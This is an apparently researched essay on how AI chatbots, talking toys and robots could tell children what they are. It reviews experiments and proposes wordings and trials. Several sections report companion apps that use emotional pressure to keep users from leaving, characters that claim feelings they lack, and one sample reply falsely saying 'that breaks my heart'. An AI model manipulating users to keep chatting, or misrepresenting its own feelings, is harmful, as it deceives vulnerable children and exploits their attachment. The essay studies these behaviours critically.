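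But that explanation compares separate studies, which also differ in other ways. The children in the 2020 experiment were also told what Nao was, since the experimenter kept calling it a machine and comparing it to a computer. None of the five studies told one group only "I am a machine" and another group only "I have no feelings". The evidence is a good reason to include the second sentence in a disclosure, but it doesn't show how much that sentence adds to the first.

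The amount of explanation may matter just as much. The experimenter's 14 explanations totalled 512 words, while a typical app notice is a line or two. If the effect comes from hearing the point repeatedly, or from seeing Nao fail, a single line could do very little. The early teams' less sensitive measures could also have missed smaller changes in what children thought.

Closeness fell in the 2023 study but did not clearly fall in the 2020 study, and neither content nor measurement explains the difference. Part of the reason may be that the later study was nearly twice as large and could detect a smaller drop. A true drop of about a quarter of a point would fit both results.

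The speaker may also matter. In the 2020 study, an adult kept interrupting with unflattering remarks about Nao, while Nao stayed friendly. A child could accept the remarks and still like Nao, or even take its side. When a friendly robot says that it has no feelings, the child hears the denial from the robot they like, and may find it harder to keep either the friendliness or the denial and ignore the other. This is a guess, because none of the studies had an adult and a robot deliver the same words.

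Members of the Amsterdam group draw different practical lessons from this work. Jochen Peter, who led the project, suggests that robots themselves should tell children in conversation that they are machines, according to CORDIS's *Future friends*, a European Commission summary of the project's studies of more than 1,600 children. Van Straten told the University of Amsterdam (2021) that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology, so it may be possible to get the benefits of such relationships without "deceiving" children. Her thesis, *The next best friend* (2021), concludes that transparency can change how children relate to a robot without preventing a relationship altogether.

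The two lessons are compatible, but how good the news is depends on the purpose of the disclosure. A hospital that wants a robot to keep a sick child company can welcome the finding that honesty reduces affection so little. The same finding should discourage a parent who hopes honesty will stop a child from becoming dependent on a companion app. Van Straten's comments also predate the 2023 experiment, in which honesty did reduce closeness somewhat.

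### What a chatbot could no longer say truthfully

Several of the explanations that worked for Nao would be false about a chatbot. The experimenter told children that Nao could not come up with riddles, could only say what was already in its computer and could not react to whatever came into their heads. A chatbot built on a language model can make up riddles, say things that were not stored in advance and respond to whatever a child types. A child who was told it couldn't would disprove this with her next message, and she might then also doubt what she was told about its feelings.

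Losing the demonstrations matters even more. The children saw Nao's limits for themselves when they heard it fail to answer "pizza" and watched it talk to an empty corner of the room. If those failures were much of what persuaded them, a written or spoken statement cannot replace the demonstrations. A chatbot also makes mistakes, but they rarely suggest that it has no mind. Its most common mistake, a fluent wrong answer, makes it seem more like a misinformed person.

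Van Straten and colleagues foresaw part of this problem when they wrote that technological progress may change what counts as transparent information about robots. They also pointed out that judging whether children see too much humanity in a machine depends on what one thinks the machine is. If talking machines are a new category between humans and objects, some anthropomorphism may be accurate. In practice, all a chatbot can still tell a child is who made it and that it doesn't feel, want or care, and a child can't check any of these statements.

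Suppose an 8-year-old tells a chatbot that her team lost 6–0. A Nao robot would have moved on to its next scripted line, but the chatbot asks whether she was in goal again, because she mentioned it last week, and says that letting in six must have felt awful. If it then adds that it has no feelings, she may find this hard to believe, because it has just imitated someone with feelings very well.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

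Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested language that an actual chatbot might use. They recruited 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, online in the United States. Each participant read two short conversations, written with the help of GPT-4.5, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The participants did not talk to a chatbot themselves.

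One chatbot has a relational style. It uses "I", expresses care and promises to be there for the student, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other has what the researchers call a transparent style. It mentions that "AI doesn't experience feelings" and otherwise sounds like an advice leaflet, referring to what research shows and what many students feel.

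Participants then chose the chatbot they would prefer, with the parents choosing for their child. These are the percentages among those who had a preference or liked both equally:

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relational | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| Transparent | 13.8 | 28.8 |
| Both equally good | 19.4 | 17.8 |

The percentages exclude 27 adolescents who did not want to chat with either chatbot, a group nearly as large as the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent style, but over half still chose the relational one. Some adolescents wrote that they appreciated the transparent chatbot's honesty.

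The adolescents also rated each chatbot on five-point scales:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The ratings don't strongly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found the transparent chatbot and the more human-like one about equally helpful. If that conclusion were right, a company could make its chatbot less human-like without making it less useful. Kim and colleagues relied on the difference in helpfulness not being statistically significant, but that gap (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant. The analyses adjusted for different characteristics of the adolescents, such as age and gender, which may explain why only the smaller gap was significant. It would be safer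 to assume that some adolescents found the transparent chatbot less helpful.

The two conversations differ in much more than the disclosure. Only one clause in the transparent chatbot's six replies says it lacks feelings, and the rest of the difference in the replies is tone. The student also tells the relational chatbot that the day was "awful" and later thanks it, but tells the transparent one that the day "wasn't good" and never thanks it. A reader could prefer the relational chatbot because it is warm, because it makes no disclosure or because the student seems to like it. The results therefore cannot show what would happen if a chatbot said that it has no feelings and was still kind about the group project.

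Both conversations marked the chatbot's lines with the word "AI", so readers saw the same identity disclosure in each. The two chatbots still differed by 0.79 points in closeness, even though readers knew that both were machines. The way an AI talks can therefore make a large difference to how close it seems to a young person who knows that it is an AI, which may be the study's most useful result for anyone drafting a disclosure.

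The measure of closeness was crude. After reading someone else's conversation with the chatbot, participants rated it on a single scale from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close". They may have been rating the chatbot's manner, or its bond with the student in the story, rather than their own feelings. Their scores therefore cannot be compared with those of the children who met Nao, who rated statements such as "Nao and I are becoming friends".

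The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have more difficult lives. On a scale where the average child scores 50, their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot. The adolescents themselves reported more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9). Their friendships were also worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms did not clearly differ. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so the exact gaps are uncertain, and the study cannot show whether stress makes a warm chatbot more attractive or something else causes both.

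If the pattern is real, it makes a plain style harder to use as a protection. The adolescents most at risk of relying on a chatbot may be the ones who least want a plain one, and they can switch to a warmer one. Kim and colleagues recommend that chatbots for young people state explicitly, and repeat over time, that they have no feelings. Their experiment is a reason to try this but not evidence that it works, since it tested neither the statement on its own nor repetition. They also suggest that future studies test each element separately, for instance by changing only the use of "I" or only a promise to be there.

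### After the first meeting

All these results come from a first meeting or a few minutes of reading. Kory Westlund and colleagues expected the effect of their introduction to start wearing off within a single session, as children reacted to the robot itself rather than to what an adult had said about it. None of these studies tested whether children who felt less close to a robot still felt that way a week later.

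Children's first impressions of robots are a poor guide to what they do later. *Children and social robots*, a doctoral thesis, reports that slightly less than 30% of children used a robot consistently over eight weeks, despite their initial enthusiasm. Another thesis, *How human are our machines*, drew on an eight-week study of children with a robot at home and found no robust long-term link between sensing that the robot was a social presence and feeling that it was a companion. Many children may have got bored because a scripted robot runs out of new things to say. A chatbot doesn't, so a child who would have dropped a robot like Nao after a fortnight may still be talking to a chatbot months after it said what it was.

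The experiments also mostly measured what children said about the machine. Kory Westlund's team did record some small behaviours, such as whether a child said goodbye to Tega, and found no difference. None of the studies measured whether a child who had heard a disclosure spent less time with the machine, bought less from it, checked its advice with an adult or was any better off. The trust questionnaire for Nao asked whether it could keep a secret, but children had little chance to tell it one during 12 minutes of sports, stories and dancing. A fall in a child's trust from 4.3 to 3.9 doesn't show whether she would tell it fewer secrets.

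## When the child already knows it is a machine

Many of the children who met Nao believed at first that it could think and feel, so they had something to learn. But a 15-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months has probably known from the first evening that it is software. In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminding such users is unlikely to protect them and may do harm. They were responding to laws that require timed reminders, such as New York's. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University.

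### The argument against reminders

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Campos-Castillo, set out four premises:

1. People who have a chatbot as a companion already know that it is not human, and they become attached to it anyway.
2. Some confide in it because it is a machine. They expect that it won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them.
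3. Confiding strengthens attachment, whether the listener is human or not.
4. People who depend on the companion can feel worse when something reminds them that it is not human.

If users already know they are talking to a machine, a reminder gives them no new information. If they confide because the listener is a machine, a reminder might encourage them to confide more and so become more attached. The article finds "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). It also criticises the American Psychological Association, whose health advisory on AI encourages developers to include reminders.

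### Attachment without any mistake

The evidence that young users know they are talking to a machine comes mainly from Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 posts about relationships with chatbots. A language model had judged the posts likely to come from 13-to-17-year-olds. Knowing that the companion was artificial "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress". *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a Character.AI user who wrote, "I'm 14, addicted to this app, and my life changes NOW!" Teenagers in that study were also embarrassed at the thought of friends learning what they had said to the characters.

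Other studies have similar findings but provide weaker evidence about minors. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of interviews by the research institute Data & Society. The participants were not confused about what chatbots are, but Oduro does not give their ages. An earlier study by Laestadius and colleagues found that some Replika users felt obliged to look after the chatbot as if it had needs of its own, according to Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*.

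These studies show that young people can become attached to an AI even when they know it is a machine, but they don't show that knowing makes no difference. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned things like attachment and distress, so they likely missed teenagers who lost interest in a character because it was only software and had little reason to post. Knowing did make a difference in the 2023 robot experiment, where children who were told what the robot lacked felt less close to it, though they had only just met it.

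### Telling secrets to a machine

The idea that people confide in chatbots because they are machines has broad but mostly indirect support. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises earlier research in which feeling that an agent will not judge them encourages people to tell it more, which deepens their reliance on it. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, report that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and confiding, particularly among socially anxious users. Neither source ties the finding to minors, but it is plausible for a 14-year-old, for whom gossip at school is a real danger.

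The best evidence that confiding builds attachment comes from a trial with adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 people in Britain talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British policy. Those who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of the gap may come from the questions used to measure reliance. One asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, which is a more natural wish after discussing personal matters than after discussing policy.

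None of this shows that a reminder makes anyone confide more. If users already have the fact firmly in mind, repeating it should change nothing. To encourage confiding, a reminder would have to make them think about talking to a machine when they otherwise wouldn't, and it could equally make them think that nobody is there to care. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn both that reminders may do nothing and that they may do harm, but the more certain the first is, the less reason there is to fear the second.

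If a girl believes that a machine can't gossip, "I am an AI" will confirm her belief. She may not realise that the company can keep what she writes, or that companion platforms, as Campos-Castillo told Higley, lack therapists' legal duty of confidentiality.

### When the thought hurts

Some users feel supported by a chatbot but sad that their supporter is artificial, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who had no one else to talk to, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI." A doctoral student told The State News that a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person would make him feel miserable, because he already knows and has no alternative.

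Laestadius expects reminders to do the most damage when someone has come to the chatbot out of loneliness, and less damage in less emotional conversations. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents with more stress and worse family relationships tended to prefer the warmer chatbot. If Laestadius is right, the young people most attached to a companion may also be the ones a reminder hurts most.

The most serious form of this concern is that a reminder could add to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died and had expressed that wish in a final message. She also told Higley about press reports on two teenagers who talked regularly with chatbots and wrote in their notebooks about "shifting", an online community's word for moving to another reality. She does not claim to know whether the chatbots, the community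 or earlier distress came first. Nothing in these accounts indicates that a reminder contributed to any of the deaths.

The evidence for distress therefore concerns a thought that users had without being prompted. A timed notice might make them have that thought more often or at a worse moment, but they might also dismiss the notice like any other pop-up.

### The case for interrupting

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, defended his state's law in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He said people know that the companion is artificial but "start to treat it like it is a human". He argued that the law's reminder interrupts them as they develop feelings and attachment.

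People often know things they aren't thinking about. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that many teenagers think both "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone", and that fluent, personal conversation can make them less aware of what they know while they are using the chatbot. The advertising research found something similar in children who understood the purpose of a commercial but didn't think about it while watching.

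Bores can also point out that the case against reminders is about people who already know they are talking to a machine. New York's law covers users of every age, and a 6-year-old who thinks the red panda in her story app gets lonely still has something to learn. Older children can learn too, since those who were told what a robot lacked also trusted it less afterwards. But those children were told much more than that it was a machine, and they hadn't had time to become attached to it.

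People who accept that users know they are talking to a machine still disagree about when to remind them. Oduro wants frequent disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, describing the chatbot's limits, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius thinks reminders are most likely to hurt in those same conversations. Both sides have a reason, since attachment grows in these conversations and a lonely person most needs the comfort then.

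### What a label did in one conversation

The most direct test so far is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,610 adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat: "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

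The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. People trusted the chatbot as much with the banner as without it, felt as understood and cared for, were as likely to say they would use it again, and were as sure that they had been in the right. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences as small as about 0.15 standard deviations, so they are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

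The two stronger warnings lowered trust and made people slightly less inclined to return, but did not make them feel less understood. The warnings also did not reliably change what people thought about the conflict or whether they meant to make amends, so thinking less of an adviser evidently doesn't stop people from absorbing its advice.

This result fits the claim that telling people what they already know does nothing. It is a weaker test of Bores's idea, since a banner that stays on screen throughout a conversation doesn't interrupt it. The conversation also had only eight turns, the participants were adults, and the researchers didn't measure attachment or distress. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which reminders interrupted some children's conversations over several weeks but not others'. Until someone does, the hope that interruptions prevent attachment and the fear that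 they cause distress are both untested.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues did vary something over weeks, namely how the chatbot behaved. By strengthening or reversing a pattern in the model's internal activity, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user's life. Every participant knew that the study was about AI. These are the average differences between those who had a warm version and those who had a cold one, in points out of 100:

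| Measure | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believed that AI is conscious and can feel | +4.9 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

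Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of each week grew, though mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. They became most attached to a moderately warm version, a little warmer than the typical model released in 2025.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or one more for every 11 if they also talked about personal matters. This is a statistical category, not a diagnosis. The warm versions made no measurable difference to emotional or social health after the month.

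The sessions lasted ten minutes or less and added up to at most three and a half hours over the month. A reminder that repeats every three hours would never have appeared during a session, yet attachment still formed.

Most participants still thought that AI is not truly conscious, but a month with a warm version moved them towards thinking that it is, while a single conversation did not. So users already know that the companion is an AI, but their belief that it feels nothing is less secure. A teenager might never forget that a companion is an AI and still gradually come to doubt that it feels nothing. That is a reason to repeat a capacity disclosure, although Kirk and colleagues did not test one and studied no minors.

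### Trying to leave

Some companion apps pressure users in ways that work whether or not the user remembers that the companion is a machine. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay.

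The researchers then gave 1,161 American adults a 15-minute conversation with an AI companion of their own making. When participants said goodbye, the companion gave one of six replies, and they could leave or carry on. The table shows what they did next, on average:

| The companion's reply | Seconds before leaving | Further messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.6 |
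| It grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction | 63 | 1.6 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| It is surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| It begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement. The multiple is large because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing afterward. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

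The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but one still stayed to reply, "you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity explained the effect of the most successful line, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other lines. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. In a sample of people who wrote back at least once, 43% answered politely, and three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

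The otter in the earlier example tried two of these tactics at bedtime, its loneliness and the dragon's egg. A capacity disclosure counters only the appeal to loneliness, and pleading was among the weakest tactics in this experiment. The egg is just as interesting when a machine tells the story. Guilt could matter more to a child who has spent months with the same character, since people have little to feel guilty about after a 15-minute chat with a stranger.

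What the character says can also contradict a reminder that it is a machine. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found expressions of vulnerability and pining from the start of conversations. When users said they would stop using the app, characters expressed hurt or confusion and asked them to justify it. A 12-year-old who reads that the companion feels nothing, and then sees it act hurt, has to decide which to believe.

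### Which children a reminder could help or hurt

The likely effect depends on what the child already believes and on which harm is in question.

| Child and risk | Likely effect of a reminder | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any child who takes the agent for a human | Helps, if the child notices and understands it | Follows from what the statement says; no trial over time |
| Aged about 6 to 10, thinks the agent has feelings | Helps somewhat, if it says that the agent has none | Fair at 8 to 10, from randomised robot experiments; very thin below 8 |
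| Teenager already attached to a companion | Little or nothing from "I am an AI" | Reddit posts by probable teenagers; one label trial with adults |
| Teenager who is isolated or in distress | Could hurt | Users' own accounts and single cases; no trial |
| Child who confides because machines don't gossip | Nothing, or slightly more confiding | Indirect and mostly from adults |
| Child whom the agent presses to stay | Little or nothing | Good evidence that the pressure works on adults who know; no test of adding a reminder |
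| Child who trusts wrong advice | Nothing from "I am an AI"; an account of the machine's limits may lower trust | One label trial with adults; robot experiments with children |

The evidence is weakest for isolated teenagers, whom a mistake could harm the most. A trial of ordinary size could show whether reminders make these teenagers lonelier on average, but it could easily miss a rare and serious reaction. If reminders caused a crisis in one user in a thousand, a trial that reminded a thousand teenagers would include about one such case on average, and researchers could not tell it from a crisis that would have happened anyway.

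## How to write the statement and test it

Developers have to decide what to tell children before anyone has run the long trials that would show what works. The evidence favours some wordings and counts against others, but it is too limited for a company to skip testing its own wording.

### What to include

The short statement "I am an AI" helps a child who thinks a person is typing, but it does almost nothing for users who already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot raised their support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label before and during the chat. Of the people shown the prominent label, 97.8% remembered it, but at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they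 had talked to an AI.

A third group saw the same label plus the bot's instructions, which told it which side to argue, how to persuade and to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This is a strong argument for telling users who is behind a chatbot and what they want, but designers should expect a smaller effect with children. Most adults would be on guard if they learned that a campaign had told a bot to hide its purpose, but "the company earns more if you chat for longer" is much less alarming. The experiment also disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A child under about 8 may not see how a company's income relates to a chat about an otter's favourite pens. The statement should still include this information, because a child cannot work it out from "I am an AI". Companies have a reason to leave it out, since participants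 who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign.

The robot experiments support telling children that the agent has no feelings, though nobody has tested a single sentence saying so, and children can't check it. They can check some other limits and may take them seriously. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with talking plush toys from the company Curio. When a toy said it could not draw, one boy wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note. Another boy tickled a toy's toes and noticed that it didn't react. A toy could tell children that it can't feel tickling and let them try. That wouldn't prove that the toy never gets lonely, but it might make the rest of the statement easier to believe.

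To protect children from wrong advice, the most important limit to tell them about is that the agent makes mistakes. Ozturk and colleagues describe earlier research in which learners adopted fewer incorrect answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. The warning should therefore probably appear beside the doubtful answer rather than in a general notice the child read days earlier.

The statement should also give the child someone else to talk to. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), an interview study of child-safety experts, quotes one who wanted chatbots to offer empathy, connect children with adults and provide resources suited to their age. This is professional judgment, and no trial has tested whether such a line makes a child more likely to tell anyone. Many young people who take their problems to an AI say they have nobody they trust, so a statement that says "talk to a trusted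 adult" should also offer an alternative, such as a helpline.

### Who should deliver it

An app can show the statement on the screen, play it in a separate voice, or have the character say it. The influencer experiment supports keeping the statement outside the character, but *Transparent robots* supports having the character say it. No study has compared these two approaches directly.

Having the agent answer for itself also has a practical advantage. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that a language model should acknowledge that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A company that builds a product on the model can leave out a label, but according to the paper it can't remove this behaviour on its own. The paper proposes this as an addition to labels, so the app can make the opening statement and disclose who earns money, and the character can confirm what it is when the child asks.

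A parent is probably the best person to tell children under 6, though this too is untested. A toy company can help by giving parents two sentences to say when they open the box.

### When to deliver it

A notice before the story starts may come weeks before the child needs it. A better time to tell her is when she asks the AI questions. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed AI versions of their own toys at a summer school and then tested them. They most often probed the toy's identity and what it knew. Their lessons had encouraged testing, so children at home may ask less. But the children with the Curio toys also began by asking about names, birthdays and favourite things.

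A child who asks a toy "When's your birthday?" is waiting for the answer, so they will probably pay more attention to it than to most notices. The toy could answer honestly and keep the game going by saying, "I don't have one, because I'm a toy with a computer inside. When's yours?"

Reminders are also useful just before a decision. A child about to buy something needs to know who gets the money, and one about to follow health advice needs to know that it could be wrong. Reminders on a timer aren't tied to these moments. Companies repeatedly asked Neugnot-Cerioli and her colleagues how often an AI should remind users that it is not a person, but no study yet gives a number. Where the law allows a choice, tying reminders to events seems better than scheduling them.

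If a child is in distress, help should come first, and any reminder should be a small part of the response. Campos-Castillo, who is sceptical of routine reminders, told Higley that finding the right wording and timing should be a top research priority.

People who already use a companion need extra care. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. When an update made it colder, the user felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing that it was not human. A company that adds a capacity disclosure should avoid changing the character's whole manner on the same day, and should tell users beforehand what will change.

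### Children who cannot read

A 5-year-old with a talking toy needs to hear the statement. She can't go back over speech, so the statement has to be short, and the toy should repeat it when she asks "What?" A voice different from the character's would help her notice that the statement isn't part of the story. Children also pass toys to siblings and friends, which is a reason to play the statement at the start of every session. These suggestions are inferred from how toys work, because the few comparisons of spoken and written labels used advertising and gave mixed results.

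The agent also has to recognise when a child is asking whether it is a person. A child who says "Are you alive?" or "Is there a man in there?" is asking this. A child who says "Are you the real Elsa?" may not be, but "I'm a toy that talks like Elsa" answers the question either way.

The child should also learn how to end the conversation. The Curio toys stopped only when told "go to sleep". One boy tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", but the toy kept suggesting things to do. He later complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A toy for young children should accept any ordinary way of saying stop, and have an off switch.

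### When the agent contradicts the statement

The same toys show how a product can undermine an honest statement. One said its birthday was 28 August and suggested a rocket party. When a toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them hugged it. The toys also called each other friends, so a boy asked when the friends' birthdays were. If they had opened with "I'm a machine and I don't have feelings", the children would have had to weigh that one sentence against everything they heard afterwards.

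In the robot experiments, Nao never claimed any truly human capacities, so van Straten and colleagues tested an honest statement alongside honest behaviour. It is unknown how much of the statement's effect would remain in a product whose character claims to miss the child.

Designers should therefore decide how the agent behaves before they write the statement. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest rules for teenagers' AI companions. Replies can be warm but must be honest that the system is not human. The companion should not show jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves, or imply that it has needs the user must satisfy. Users should be able to delete its memories, or leave, without emotional pressure.

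These rules allow stories, so the agent can still say "The dragon is sad that the princess has gone." But "I'm sad that you're going" is a claim about the child and the agent, and it contradicts a capacity disclosure. Before launch, a company can simulate several hundred conversations, including goodbyes, and count the replies in which the agent claims feelings or makes promises it can't keep.

### One message, three replies

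Suppose a 12-year-old types, "Nobody sat with me at lunch again. You're the only one who gets me." In each version, a label above the chat reads "AI, not a person".

| Version | The agent's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Bare label | "That sounds like a lonely lunch. Do you want to plan something for tomorrow? Is there anyone you could tell about it tonight?" |
| Contradicted label | "Oh no, that breaks my heart! I get you, and I'll always be here for you." |
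| Capacity disclosure in a kind tone | "That sounds like a lonely lunch. I'm an AI, so I can sound as if I'm sad for you, but I don't have feelings. Do you want to plan something for tomorrow? Is there anyone you could tell about it tonight?" |

The first reply is kind and contains nothing false, but it doesn't address "You're the only one who gets me." The label doesn't address it either, because she already knows she is talking to an AI.

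In the second version, the reply is false, though the label is true. The agent can't be heartbroken, and "always" lasts only as long as the company does. Character.AI's users may lose their companions if no buyer appears. She will probably give more weight to the reply than to the label, because the reply is new and about her, while the label is the same small line she sees every day.

The third reply begins with her lunch so that the disclosure doesn't sound like a rejection. One expert in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* wanted careful wording for this reason, warning that a harsh "I'm not your friend, go away" can make young people more anxious. Even the gentle version might hurt a lonely child, so the company has to test it. The third reply differs from the first by one sentence, so researchers comparing the two in a trial could attribute any difference in results to that sentence. Kim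 and colleagues could not do this with their warm and plain chatbots.

### Wording for ages 5, 9 and 14

These are drafts for testing. A company would have to change anything that isn't true of its product, and fill in its own name and a local helpline.

| Moment | Age 5, spoken | Age 9 | Age 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | "Pip is a toy with a computer inside. The computer makes Pip's words. Pip doesn't get happy or sad." | "I'm an AI, which is a computer program. I can sound as if I have feelings, but I don't." | "I'm an AI. I can sound caring, but I don't have feelings, and I can't check that you're OK." |
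| "Do you like me?" | "I'm a toy, so I can't like people. But I can play with you!" | "I'm a program, so I can't like or dislike anyone. I can still help with your story." | "I can't like anyone. The company built me to be friendly to everybody." |
| An answer that could do harm if wrong | "Ask a grown-up about that one." | "I could be wrong, even if I sound sure. Check with a grown-up before you try it." | "I could be wrong about this. Check the packet or ask a pharmacist before you take anything." |
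| Before a purchase | Make no offers at this age | "The company that made me gets money if you buy this. You don't have to." | "This is an advert. The company that runs me gets paid if you buy." |
| The child confides something painful | "That sounds sad. Tell a grown-up who looks after you." | "That sounds hard. A grown-up you trust can help in ways I can't. If there isn't one, you can call [helpline]." | "That sounds really hard. You can write about it here, but [company] keeps what you write. If you'd like to talk to a person, try [helpline]." |

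The wording for 5-year-olds avoids "real" and "person" and denies a common assumption at this age, that the toy has moods. It also includes a positive statement, that a computer makes the words. Van Straten and colleagues kept negative statements out of their questionnaires because younger children find them hard to rate, and a disclosure made up entirely of "doesn't" and "can't" may be hard to follow too.

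The statement for the 9-year-old defines AI and warns that it can sound confident and still be wrong. For the 14-year-old, the most useful part may be that the company keeps her messages, since she is less likely to know this than to know that the agent is software. This privacy warning follows a sympathetic sentence and appears beside another place to turn for help, because on its own it could stop her from confiding in anyone.

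### Ask children what it means

A company can first test the statement by playing it to a child and asking her to explain it to a friend who hasn't heard it. This test needs only a handful of children of each age. Van Straten and colleagues consulted primary school teachers about the wording of their questions and tried near-final versions on four children.

The tester then asks a question that the statement doesn't answer directly, such as "If you left Pip in a cupboard all week, how would Pip feel?" A child who repeats that Pip doesn't get happy or sad, but then says Pip would be lonely in the cupboard, has memorized the statement without understanding it. The tester could ask a 9-year-old to explain who gets the money if she buys the magic pens.

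### Run a trial

A trial randomly assigns children to different statements and keeps everything else the same. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the server never received data on which label a participant saw, so the bot could not adapt to it. The comparison group should get whatever statement the company would otherwise use. The trial should assign children individually, because classmates resemble each other and a trial that assigns whole classes needs many more children.

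Researchers should test recall late in the conversation, for instance 20 minutes after the statement, and compare the results with those of a group that never received one. In the same experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no label falsely remembered seeing one. Testing whether children use the information is more revealing. When the character suggests a purchase, a researcher can ask the child why it might be doing that, without mentioning the statement.

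The trial also has to measure what the statement is supposed to change:

| Outcome | A way to measure it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness | Agreement with statements such as "Nao and I are becoming friends" | Researchers validated the scale with a robot, at ages 7 to 11 |
| Trust | A similar scale, plus whether the child accepts a planted wrong answer | "Trustworthy" means different things at different ages |
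| Confiding | Whether the child answers an optional, mildly personal question, and how fully | Children must be free to decline, and researchers must protect the answers |
| Willingness to stop | Minutes and messages after the child first says goodbye | Some children stay out of politeness |
| Seeking an adult | Whether the child checks a doubtful answer with an adult nearby | A laboratory makes asking unusually easy |

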